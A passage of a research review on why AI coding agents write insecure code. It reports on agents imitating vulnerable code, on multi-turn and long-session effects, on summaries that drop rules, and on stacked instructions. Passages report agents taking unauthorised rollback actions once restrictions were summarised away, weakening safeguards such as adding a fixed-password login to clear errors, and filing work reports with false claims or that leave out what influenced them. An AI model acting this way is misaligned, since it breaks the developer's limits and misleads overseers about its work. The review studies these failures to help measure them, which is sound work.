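Sun and colleagues suggest that agents rank consistency with the repository above security. That would require the agent to notice the danger while writing and copy the code anyway. Recognising the danger later doesn't show that the agent noticed it while writing, because the review question directs it to look for bugs. *Broken by Default* (2026) found a similar difference between writing and reviewing in a study of AI-generated vulnerabilities in general. When asked to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, models identified 70 of 89 proven ones (78.7%). Agents may therefore fail to consider a safeguard while writing, whether or not there is an insecure example to copy.

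Asking agents for more consistency made their code less secure, which fits the ranking explanation. But the style instruction also told them to explore the existing code, so they may just have read more bad examples.

Agents rarely mentioned the vulnerability when they finished. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did. This silence is only weak evidence that the agents hadn't knowingly accepted the risk, because agents' reports leave out most of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 developer sessions and found that the agent's report referred to about one action in eleven.

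Reasoning written before the edit would be better evidence only if it mentions the specific safeguard, because the presence of security terms alone is weak evidence. In *SecReason* (2026), between 5.4% and 61.1% of programs failed security tests even though the model's reasoning included such terms. Sun and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one model, GLM 5.3, and they searched it for signs of remembered code, not for rejected safeguards.

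Imitation is therefore well supported as a description of what the agents did. Whether they noticed the risk and chose consistency anyway remains open.

### How far to trust an agent's explanation

In a separate copy of each conversation, Sun and colleagues asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of the explanations, the agent said it had followed other code with a similar vulnerability. The experiment supports these explanations on average, since changing the similar code changed how often the agents wrote vulnerable programs.

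An individual explanation is less reliable. The agent writes it with the whole session in its context, so it may notice that its code resembles the MyEID function, as an outside reader could, and infer a likely cause instead of reporting what influenced it. Even if the agent did copy the function, it might have left out the length check without any example.

Explanations contain some information about how a model decides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make simple decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the same model's decision on a slightly different input, with and without the explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation.

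A tester could adapt this method to code. After an agent cites the MyEID function, a second model reads the explanation and predicts whether the agent would include the length check if that function had one. The tester then adds the check to the function and reruns the task several times. If the new code is still vulnerable, the cited function was probably not the main cause.

Agents can also fail to mention what influenced them. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) added misleading statements to medical questions. Depending on the model and the type of statement, the models mentioned the misleading statement in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces but in only 7% to 90% of their visible answers. The remaining 23.5% of explanations in the coding experiment may therefore include cases of imitation. The comparison is imperfect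 because the coding agents had to explain their choice and the medical models did not.

Confident explanations of technical causes need checking too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 25 presented a cause as established when the evidence did not rule out others. These claims concerned the software, not the agent's own choices, but an agent can make the same mistake when explaining its code.

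### How insecure code could spread

Sun and colleagues warn that imitation could create a cycle in which an agent copies a vulnerability, a developer accepts the code, and the next agent finds two insecure examples instead of one. This is plausible because five neighbours had a larger effect than one. However, each experiment covers a single contribution, so it is unknown how quickly a real project would deteriorate.

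Secure code could spread in the same way. On the web tasks, nearby secure code helped about as much as nearby insecure code hurt, so whether security improves or worsens may depend on which kind of example agents find first or most often. Fixing one instance of a vulnerability but not similar code elsewhere would still leave agents an insecure example to copy.

Old commented-out code is another possible source of insecure code. Huang and colleagues found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python repositories, and about a fifth of the commented-out lines they could analyse contained a detectable defect. Insecure code can also spread before a developer commits it. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) found that when an editor suggests a developer's next change, insecure patterns from the developer's recent edits can reappear in the suggestions.

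## Testing the effect of long sessions and changing requests

Sun and colleagues tested one contribution at a time, but developers often keep a session open while they extend a request, change their minds or ask for cleaner code. The context then fills with earlier requests and the agent's own earlier code. In the largest experiment on this kind of context, the main harm was that less of the code worked, though the code that still worked was also somewhat less secure. In very long sessions, summaries also replace old messages, and they tend to keep the task but lose the developer's restrictions.

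### One request spread over three turns

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MT-Sec, a benchmark built from 792 single requests that already had functional and security tests. About half came from BaxBench and the rest from SecCodePLT, a set of short Python tasks. GPT-4o rewrote each request as three different conversations of three requests each, for a total of 2,376 tasks.

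One original request asks for a function that runs any system command the user names, with its arguments. If the function doesn't check its input, an attacker can run commands of their own. The three conversations reach this function in different ways:

- **Expansion** starts with commands that take no arguments, then allows one argument, then any number.
- **Editing** starts with a fixed command. In the last request, the developer has changed their mind and wants any command the user names.
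- **Refactoring** asks for the whole function first and then has the model split it into smaller ones.

All three types of conversation end with the same goal as the single request, so the original tests still apply to the final code. Three security experts checked whether each conversation contained everything the tests require. For 93.1% of the conversations, at least two experts agreed that it did, and Rawal and colleagues rewrote the rest by hand.

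### Lost function and lost security

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4, which had the highest average secure pass rate across the three kinds of conversation. The functional pass rate and the secure share are calculated from the published secure pass rate and the published rate of correct but exploitable code.

| Claude Opus 4 | Functional | Secure | Correct but exploitable | Secure share of working code |
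|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 64.6% | 51.9% | 12.7% | 80% |
| Expansion | 45.5% | 30.8% | 14.7% | 68% |
| Editing | 55.2% | 41.7% | 13.5% | 76% |
| Refactoring | 58.8% | 47.7% | 11.1% | 81% |

In the logarithmic split introduced earlier, lost function accounts for 67% of the fall in the secure pass rate under expansion, and the lower secure share accounts for the other 33%. The pattern is similar for GPT-5, with 74% due to lost function. Under refactoring, Claude Opus 4's secure share barely changed, so asking for tidier code reduced function somewhat but caused no measurable loss of security.

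GPT-5's secure pass rate under expansion fell further when the model ran inside an agent. The drop was 16.5 percentage points without an agent, 21.1 with Codex, 25.3 with OpenHands and 27.3 with Aider. Rawal and colleagues saw the agents confuse files, make faulty tool calls and create the wrong files, and these errors compounded from turn to turn. Loss of functionality still accounted for 68% to 71% of the agents' decline.

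The secure share fell under expansion, as the hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't prove that working programs lost safeguards. With Aider, 14.8% of programs were correct but exploitable both before and after expansion, so every program that stopped being secure could have stopped working. But if expansion had broken working programs at random, that share would have dropped to about 9%. Either some programs lost a safeguard or secure programs broke more often than exploitable ones, and the published rates aren't enough to tell which.

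The benchmark's grading of expansion may also exaggerate the loss of function. Rawal and colleagues joined the code from all three turns before testing it, because each turn might produce only part of the program. An early draft could then conflict with a later one, which would never happen to a developer editing a single file. Refusals explain a little more of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the time in the conversations, including on some tasks it completed when they were given as single requests.

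### Related and unrelated earlier turns

A conversation is longer than a single request, so length alone might have caused the decline. To check this, Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two turns with requests from unrelated tasks. On the Python half of the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini had a secure pass rate of 56.8% with a single request, 58% after two unrelated turns and 38.7% after related turns. The unrelated conversations averaged about 566 tokens, twice as long as the expansion conversations.

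Small models were less robust. Qwen3 8B lost about 6 points after unrelated turns, compared with 12 under expansion. The unrelated turns were only a few hundred tokens long, so this control doesn't cover sessions that run to tens of thousands. Its results do agree with those of Yu and colleagues, who found almost no harm from 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code.

Another control combined the three expansion requests into one long prompt, so the model had to do the same work without producing code in between.

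| Secure pass rate | Single request | Three requests in one prompt | Three separate turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

Between 72% and 82% of each model's decline appeared only when the requests came in separate turns, so the extra wording and steps explain less than a third of it.

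One plausible explanation is that the model's own first draft serves as an insecure example for later code. Suppose a developer first asks for an endpoint that saves the site's logo as `logo.png`. That code needs no filename check, because nobody outside the project chooses the name. If the developer then asks the agent to accept pictures from users, the same code becomes unsafe, and the agent has to notice that it now needs a new safeguard. Rawal and colleagues tested only the final code, so their results can't confirm this explanation. A tester could replace the first draft with one that already checks filenames and see whether the check is still in the final code.

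In a small trial with 50 tasks, secure pass rates fell further with more turns. The rate for o4-mini fell from 54% with one turn to 48% with three, 42% with five, and 38% with both seven and ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% to 46%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 44% to 32%. Each task accounts for two percentage points, so the changes between individual steps are unreliable. The results also don't separate function from security.

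### Editing code by differences

Coding tools often have the model write only the lines to change, called a diff, instead of the whole program. Rawal and colleagues repeated the editing conversations using diffs. The model wrote a full program in the first turn and diffs in the next two, with the current code in its context each time.

| Model | Functional, full program → diff | Secure, full program → diff | Secure share of working code |
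|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.6% → 56.9% | 48.1% → 37.7% | 77% → 66% |
| o3 | 60.6% → 60.1% | 46.9% → 44.6% | 77% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 57.1% → 37.4% | 42.9% → 22.6% | 75% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.3% → 51.7% | 41.5% → 30.5% | 69% → 59% |
| GPT-4o | 56.1% → 48.9% | 40.1% → 29.1% | 71% → 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% → 52.1% | 39.4% → 29.7% | 67% → 57% |

This part of MT-Sec best fits the hypothesis. For o4-mini, o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lower secure share accounts for more than half of the loss. The rate of correct but exploitable code also rose for all six models, by up to 4.7 points, even though fewer programs worked, so some programs probably kept working but lost a safeguard. However, the experiment changed the answer format and not the amount of context, so it shows a risk of editing in turns but not that a fuller context makes that risk worse.

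The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and later agents have had much more training in editing code. But newer tests still show a loss of function over several turns. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) compared agents that extended a finished reference project with agents that had to keep building on their own code. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when extending the reference project. The stronger agents more often failed by mishandling corrections or breaking working features, while the weaker ones missed early requirements.

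*EvoWeb* (2026) gave agents 320 successive requests across 32 web applications. Runtime errors became more frequent as requests accumulated, although the applications usually still built. Combining features from different requests was harder than adding a new feature or preserving an old one. Safeguards such as ownership checks also often have to work across several features, but neither benchmark reports security results.

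### Repeated revision of the same code

Code can also lose safeguards through repeated revision. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) tested this with ten C and Java programs in which static analysis and expert review had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row, with no human edits. Depending on the condition, the prompts asked for more speed, more features, better security or general improvement.

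Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Across all rounds, requests for features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for security to 38.

People often cite this study for a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. That figure appears only in the abstract. The results list critical vulnerabilities by type of prompt but not by round, so readers can't check the increase.

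The rise in vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret. The original programs had no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only go up. New features add code that can contain flaws, and the number of vulnerabilities did rise with code complexity. Shukla and colleagues recorded whether each program still worked but didn't publish those results, so we can't tell from the study whether security or functionality declined first.

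In some of their examples, the model removed a safeguard. GPT-4o removed a bounds check from a memory function in the first round when asked to make the code faster. In the second round of another example, where it was asked only to improve a database function, it dropped parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from database commands. Both losses happened before many revisions had accumulated.

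*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the revision sequences ended with more alarms from the static analyser Semgrep than they started with. The share was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but these figures count only critical and high-severity alarms, while the GPT-4o figure counts alarms of every severity. The use of newer models therefore may not explain the whole difference. The average number of critical and high-severity alarms stayed almost the same for Claude and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

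Static analysis also missed some of the damage. After a request to simplify the code, one model deleted a function named `validate_user_input`. The program no longer checked its input, but two analysers reported nothing new because the database queries were still parameterised. Chen, Bian and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code as well. It found more security problems at the end than at the start in 12.5% of GPT-5-Nano's unprotected sequences, and more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, in 42.5%.

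That comparison suggests that reliability suffers more often, but on average the number of security problems per program rose by 0.19, while the number of reliability problems fell by 0.11. The reviewing model's judgements also can't replace functional and exploit tests, so it remains unclear whether security or reliability declines first under repeated revision.

The study offers some evidence that functional feedback preserves functionality at the expense of security. When Chen, Bian and colleagues accepted a revision only if it passed the functional tests, the share of sequences with more security problems rose from 12.5% to 22.9%. However, each condition had only about 96 sequences, so this difference could be due to chance.

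### Security over several tasks in one session

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of session length more directly by giving agents unrelated tasks before the ones it measured. It used Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running Qwen3.6. Each sequence began with a task on which the agent wrote working but exploitable code. The agent then saw the failing security tests and successfully repaired the code in 85.7% of cases. After zero, three or six tasks involving other types of weakness, it received two new tasks involving the original type. One was a variant of the repaired task and the other was a different problem.

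| Correct but exploitable code on the later task | Variant of the repaired task | Different problem, same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New session, no earlier repair | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| Same session, no tasks in between | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Same session, three tasks in between | 17.1% | 24.0% |
| Same session, six tasks in between | 15.4% | 25.1% |

The repair helped with variants of the same task, and six intervening tasks barely weakened its effect. This is evidence against rapid forgetting, at least when the agent has seen the vulnerability and fixed it.

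The last column is more worrying. For a different problem, the repair didn't help, and the rate of exploitable code rose as the session grew longer, in line with the hypothesis. Guo and colleagues mark only significant improvements, so their table doesn't show whether this rise is significant, and with just 14 sequences it could easily be chance. They also don't report functional pass rates for these runs, so part of the rise may come from more programs working.

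Starting a new session removed nearly all the benefit of the repair. Agents in new sessions wrote exploitable code in 26.7% of runs, averaged over both kinds of later task, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the vulnerability. None of the agents in new sessions had recorded the repair, although their memory features were on.

### What a summary leaves out

A long session can lose information in a similar way while it is still running, when the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of agents' source code, lists Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode among the agents that do this automatically when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens.

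Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what these summaries drop. In one test, an agent had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and an executable copy. The prompt set three rules against cheating: write an original implementation, don't copy the existing program, and don't use the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

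How often the harness summarised had no measurable effect on the agents' scores on this test. On another test, which required agents to reproduce machine-learning research, frequent summaries lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from about 0.60 to 0.38 but made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files but cannot recover a rule that existed only in the conversation.

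Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in real sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

This is probably the clearest case of a non-functional requirement disappearing before a functional one, but it concerns stated requirements, and the hypothesis is about unstated ones. Suppose a developer mentions at the start of a session that users' pictures are private, and the agent later summarises its progress as "upload endpoint finished, thumbnails next". The agent can still find the endpoint and the project's filename helper on disk, but it no longer has the remark about privacy, which could have prompted ownership checks in every later feature.

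A missing rule matters only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated office and server tasks. In one, the agent had to prepare the rollback of a faulty software release but wait for the release owner's approval before carrying it out. The task was urgent, and the rollback tool was available.

| What the agent had in context | Runs with an unauthorised action |
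|---|---|
| The full conversation | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that kept the restrictions | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that left them out | 87 of 100 |

Summarising did no harm when the summary kept the restrictions. Ying and colleagues removed the restrictions on purpose, so the 87% figure does not measure how often real summaries cause violations. They also ran this comparison on four kinds of task where violations had been frequent. Across all ten kinds in the earlier experiment, the violation rate without the restrictions was 62%.

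The result is also relevant to implicit requirements. Many engineers would ask before rolling back a live service, even if no one had told them to ask. When the instruction was missing, the agents rarely took this precaution on their own.

A model can also become less likely to follow a rule that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from deletion of the rule and cites Gamage's finding that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows. A tester can tell the two apart by saving the exact prompt the model received just before it broke the rule. If the rule is missing from that prompt, summarization removed it, and a model with better recall would not have helped.

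### Explicit instructions about security

Some security preferences hold up well over a session. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 successive requests and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by reusing a cached login instead of checking the user's token again. In the reverse experiment, the instruction was to always check the token. The code contained comments opposing the instruction, ranging from a colleague's tip to warnings about regulators.

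GPT-5 mini soon began to violate the insecure instruction, and by the ninth request its code checked the token in every run, even though the instruction prohibited this. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model hardly deviated from the instruction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry in experiments on hard-coded passwords and on the privacy of user records. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which stopped protecting privacy in response to comments that the full data was more useful.

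These results are evidence against a general tendency for agents to neglect security as a session goes on. For two of the three models, most of the drift was towards security. But both the instruction and the comments mentioned security, which made it hard to miss. An agent asked to write an upload endpoint gets no such reminder about filenames. Saebo and colleagues also ran each condition only ten times, on small projects, and did not measure whether the code worked.

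Each request also exposed the agent to more comments arguing for the same side, so the number of requests doesn't measure context load alone here either. Without those comments, Haiku 4.5 rarely disobeyed at any point, so the repeated arguments probably mattered more than the length of the session.

### Forgotten and unrecognised requirements in real applications

Controlled tests can't show how often forgetting causes vulnerabilities in practice. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for evidence in real projects. Vibe coding means describing an application to an AI agent and letting it do nearly all the work. From 9,041 vibe-coded projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, they sampled 200 web applications that were publicly online. AI agents searched these for vulnerabilities, and two security experts checked each one. After the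 checks, 1,186 vulnerabilities remained, and 18 of the 200 applications had none.

The experts then read the code and its history to judge how each vulnerability had arisen.

| Class | What went wrong | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A protection did not reach all the code that needed it | 110 | 9.3% |
| Memory | The agent postponed a security task and never finished it | 50 | 4.2% |
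| Objective | The agent chose an insecure design suited to a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| Objective | The agent weakened a safeguard to fix a visible error | 100 | 8.4% |
| Knowledge | The code broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% |
| Knowledge | The agent left a security step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| Knowledge | The agent followed an insecure instruction or relied on a false technical assumption | 22 | 1.9% |

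Memory defects account for 160 vulnerabilities, or 13.5%, and knowledge defects for 752, or 63.4%. This suggests that most vulnerabilities come from requirements the agent never recognised. The result also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that agents almost never prevent weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy.

The classification can't show whether an agent forgot a rule or never considered it, because both can produce identical code. The experts could identify forgetting only when the code contained evidence of it. In one application, the login code included a note to add password verification later, but the agent never added it. If an agent had read about a filename rule early on and forgotten it, the code would contain no such note, and the experts would probably have classified the error as a knowledge defect.

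Some memory defects may not involve forgetting either. In another application, the agent required a key for a new group of addresses but left 11 older ones open. It may have forgotten the older addresses or never looked for them. The effect of lost context could therefore be larger or smaller than 13.5%.

The 100 weakened safeguards come closest to cases of an agent giving up security to get code working. In one case, the agent couldn't get past an authentication error, so it added a second login route with a fixed password. This fits the feedback explanation, since only the error was visible and not the danger, and it can happen without a crowded context.

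Larger applications had more vulnerabilities in total but fewer per line of code. Applications with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, while those with over 20,000 had 0.22. If long development steadily weakened security, one might expect the rate to rise with size. However, large projects may contain more routine code, and an audit may miss more of their vulnerabilities, either of which would lower the measured rate.

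Deng and colleagues also restored projects to their state before 70 of the vulnerabilities appeared and, in three runs for each, asked an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra for the same feature. Vulnerabilities classed as memory defects returned in 19.6% of runs, almost the same as the 20.0% for knowledge defects. Objective defects returned in 37.7% of runs.

As described, these runs began with the project and a new request, without the original conversation. So even the supposed memory defects can occur without a long session. The experiment can't show whether the original conversation would have made them more likely, because it has no matching runs that included it.

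Across all versions of the experiment, which varied the model, the prompt and the harness, 434 runs reproduced the vulnerability. In 90 of these, the agent mentioned the risk and wrote the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

Forgetting is more prominent in developers' complaints. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 547 safety incidents that users of coding tools reported on GitHub. They labelled 89 as contextual forgetting, such as overriding a rule set earlier in the session, and 41 as insecure coding; some incidents had several labels. Users readily notice when an agent ignores something they said, but they may not notice a missing filename check until someone exploits it. Forgetting is therefore probably overrepresented in these reports compared with failures to meet requirements that nobody mentioned.

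## Testing the effect of many explicit requirements

Developers also deliberately add rules about architecture, libraries and style to an agent's context. In the most direct experiment on coding agents, adding such rules made the software work less well, although the agents mostly followed the rules. Little research has tested whether these rules also make agents less likely to meet unstated security requirements.

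### The same web service under stricter specifications

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had agents repeatedly write the server for Conduit, a demonstration blogging site. Conduit's published interface defines 19 operations on articles, comments, users, profiles and tags. Every task uses the same interface and the same tests, which send 32 requests to the running server and make 291 checks (assertions) on its replies.

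Every prompt names one of eight web frameworks. It may also require up to three other things:

- **Architecture:** the code must have four layers in separate folders, and each layer may import only from the layer below.
- **Database:** the server must store its data in PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- **Data access:** an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that translates between a program's objects and database rows, must handle the queries.

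| Level | Requirements besides the framework | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8 |
| 1 | Architecture or database | 24 |
| 2 | Database plus either architecture or ORM | 32 |
| 3 | Architecture, database and ORM | 16 |

The agent starts these 80 tasks with an empty folder and makes three attempts at each. It can start the server and try it out, but it can't run the official tests.

### One Flask task at every level

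At level 0, the prompt contains the interface description, about 500 lines long, and an instruction to use Flask. One operation marks an article as a user's favourite. Nothing in the prompt requires a database, so a simple solution could keep the articles in memory:

```python
@app.post("/api/articles/<slug>/favorite")
@login_required
def favorite(slug):
    article = articles[slug]                 # a Python dictionary
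    article["fans"].add(current_user.name)
    return {"article": as_json(article)}
```

At level 1, the prompt adds the layered architecture. The operation is still the same, but the code for it now spans several files that have to agree with each other:

```python
# routes/articles.py
return {"article": article_service.favorite(slug, current_user.name)}

# services/articles.py
article = article_repository.add_fan(slug, username)
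```

At level 2, the data must also go into PostgreSQL, and the server must create the tables when it starts. The repository layer might contain these lines:

```python
db.execute("INSERT INTO favorites VALUES (%s, %s)", (user_id, article_id))
db.commit()
```

If the agent forgets `commit`, the reply can look right while the next request finds the article unmarked. Level 3 replaces the SQL with the SQLAlchemy ORM:

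```python
session.add(Favorite(user_id=user_id, article_id=article_id))
session.commit()
```

The test sends the same request at all four levels and expects `favorited` to change from false to true.

### Results at each level

Dente and colleagues used two agents. The minimal mini-SWE-agent works only through shell commands, while OpenHands has dedicated tools for editing and searching. The table shows the assertion pass rate, which is the average share of the 291 checks that a program passed. A program that broke a structural requirement scored zero. The last column shows how often a program passed every check and met every structural requirement.

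| Model and agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Complete success, level 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-SWE-agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 25.0% → 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 62.5% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, mini-SWE-agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 45.8% → 6.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% | 45.8% → 4.2% |
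| Qwen3-235B, mini-SWE-agent | 29.6% | 10.7% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 20.8% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, OpenHands | 26.2% | 17.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 12.5% → 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5*, mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% → 25.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5*, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 41.7% → 8.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5*, mini-SWE-agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% | 66.7% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2*, mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% | 58.3% → 25.0% |

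\* Tested on 16 tasks instead of 80.

Eight of these configurations passed more than half of the assertions at level 0. By level 3, the share of assertions they passed had fallen by an average of 30 percentage points, and their average rate of complete success had fallen from 51% to 17%. An eleventh configuration, which used the small model Devstral-Small, passed hardly any assertions at any level.

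The overall decline is convincing, but the changes from one level to the next are less so. The models marked with an asterisk had only 12 runs per level, so GPT-5.2's apparent recovery at level 3 could easily be chance.

### The database did most of the damage

If the number of requirements caused the decline, each new requirement should lower the assertion pass rate. To check this, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in just one requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the pass rate by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and the layered architecture by 9.1. The two ORMs lowered it by only 1.5 and 0.6 points, both within the margin of error.

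So the work a requirement adds matters more than the number of requirements. A database adds tables, queries and transactions, all of which can go wrong. An ORM only changes how the agent writes queries it needed anyway. The errors fit this explanation. Under mini-SWE-agent, 71% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures were logic errors, and nearly half of those involved wrong queries or crashes in the database code.

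The stricter tasks also made the agents work longer. The average run processed 1.0 million input tokens at level 0 and 3.1 million at level 3, counting text again each time the agent re-sent it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more requirements from the effect of a longer session.

The framework mattered about as much as the other requirements combined. These are averages over all levels for GPT-5-mini and the two Qwen models:

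| Framework | Assertion pass rate |
|---|---|
| Express | 51.4% |
| Koa | 50.7% |
| Flask | 49.3% |
| aiohttp | 38.4% |
| Fastify | 31.7% |
| Django | 25.4% |
| FastAPI | 24.2% |
| Hono | 18.5% |

Dente and colleagues attribute the low scores of Django and FastAPI to behaviour that isn't explicit in the code. But the ranking depends on the agent and model. FastAPI scored 63.1% with Qwen3-Coder-Next under mini-SWE-agent and 24.7% with GPT-5-mini under OpenHands.

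Fastify's default of rejecting certain POST requests with an empty body caused half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors under mini-SWE-agent.

FastAPI automatically checks input against declared types, but in Flask the agent has to write that validation itself, so these scores don't mean that the simpler frameworks are a safer choice.

### Broken behaviour, intact structure

If the hypothesis is right, code should fail non-functional requirements before functional ones. The reverse seems to have happened here, at least for requirements stated in the prompt. When Dente and colleagues scored only behaviour, the average loss was 28 points, compared with 30 when structural violations also counted. Among programs that passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke a structural requirement.

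Partly working programs may have broken the rules more often. For Qwen3-Coder-Next under OpenHands at level 3, ignoring the violations raises the assertion pass rate from 27.6% to 30.0%. Programs that broke a rule therefore account for about 8% of the assertions passed.

The structural checks are also lenient. They search the code for patterns and pass programs that have only three of the four layers. For the ORM, a program passes if it lists SQLAlchemy as a dependency, even if it sends raw SQL. Dente and colleagues point out that missed violations can't exaggerate the decline in their combined score, but they could hide a decline in structure, which matters when the question is whether structure or function declines first.

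A second set of 20 tasks comes closer to testing implicit requirements. Dente and colleagues took five finished Conduit projects, removed features such as comments, and asked agents to restore them. The prompt doesn't mention the architecture or database, so the agent has to infer both from the remaining code. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 55% of its attempts under OpenHands and 50% under mini-SWE-agent, and no other model reached 50%. But these tasks have no version with fewer requirements, and the tests check only behaviour. The results therefore show that such work is difficult, but not whether the agents neglected the unstated conventions.

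### Compliance as the number of instructions grows

Other studies add smaller instructions that don't change the program's behaviour. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added one to five instructions about line length, documentation, error handling and similar matters to 2,195 programming problems. Across 31 models, the functional pass rate on the more realistic problems fell by 2.5% of its original value with one instruction and by 5.8% with five. When the five instructions arrived one at a time over several turns, the pass rate fell by 9.3%, though the models followed more of the instructions than when they received them all at once.

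The usual measure of compliance, whether a model follows every instruction, exaggerates how fast compliance falls as instructions are added. On the realistic problems, Claude 4 Opus followed a single instruction 88.8% of the time and all five instructions 46.8% of the time. If it had followed each of the five 88.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would have followed all five only 55% of the time. On the same assumption, the observed 46.8% corresponds to about 86% per instruction, so the model followed each instruction only slightly less often when given five. Claude 4 Opus also wrote slightly more working programs with five instructions than with none.

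Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found a pattern closer to the hypothesis. They added one to six style instructions to 500 basic Python problems. The share of programs that passed the tests stayed roughly stable, while the share that also followed every instruction fell sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 2% of the time when it was one of six.

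Such a collapse probably comes from a conflict between two requirements. The full set always includes an instruction to add a licence notice, and a model that pastes the notice in long lines breaks the length limit. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which GPT-5-mini broke four of its seven other instructions by following one to output JSON, a structured data format. A tester who sees compliance fall should therefore check whether any two requirements conflict before attributing the fall to the number of requirements.

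Harada and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went through the instructions one by one, which is a good way to meet stated requirements. But this method could still leave out a filename check that the instructions don't mention, however few instructions there are.

Researchers have tested much longer lists mainly outside coding. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords. The strongest models held steady up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review, describes a test of five models in which almost every answer broke at least one rule by the time there were 80 rules. Models can produce this result while following most of the rules, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time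 would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers.

### Newer agents and instruction files

More recent evidence suggests that additional instructions need not reduce task completion. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested coding agents on 358 tasks in existing projects, with constraints on matters such as which files to change, which tools to use and what to report. Adding the constraints raised task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points across 14 configurations, though some configurations did worse. Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline agent, met only 70.1% of the individual constraints.

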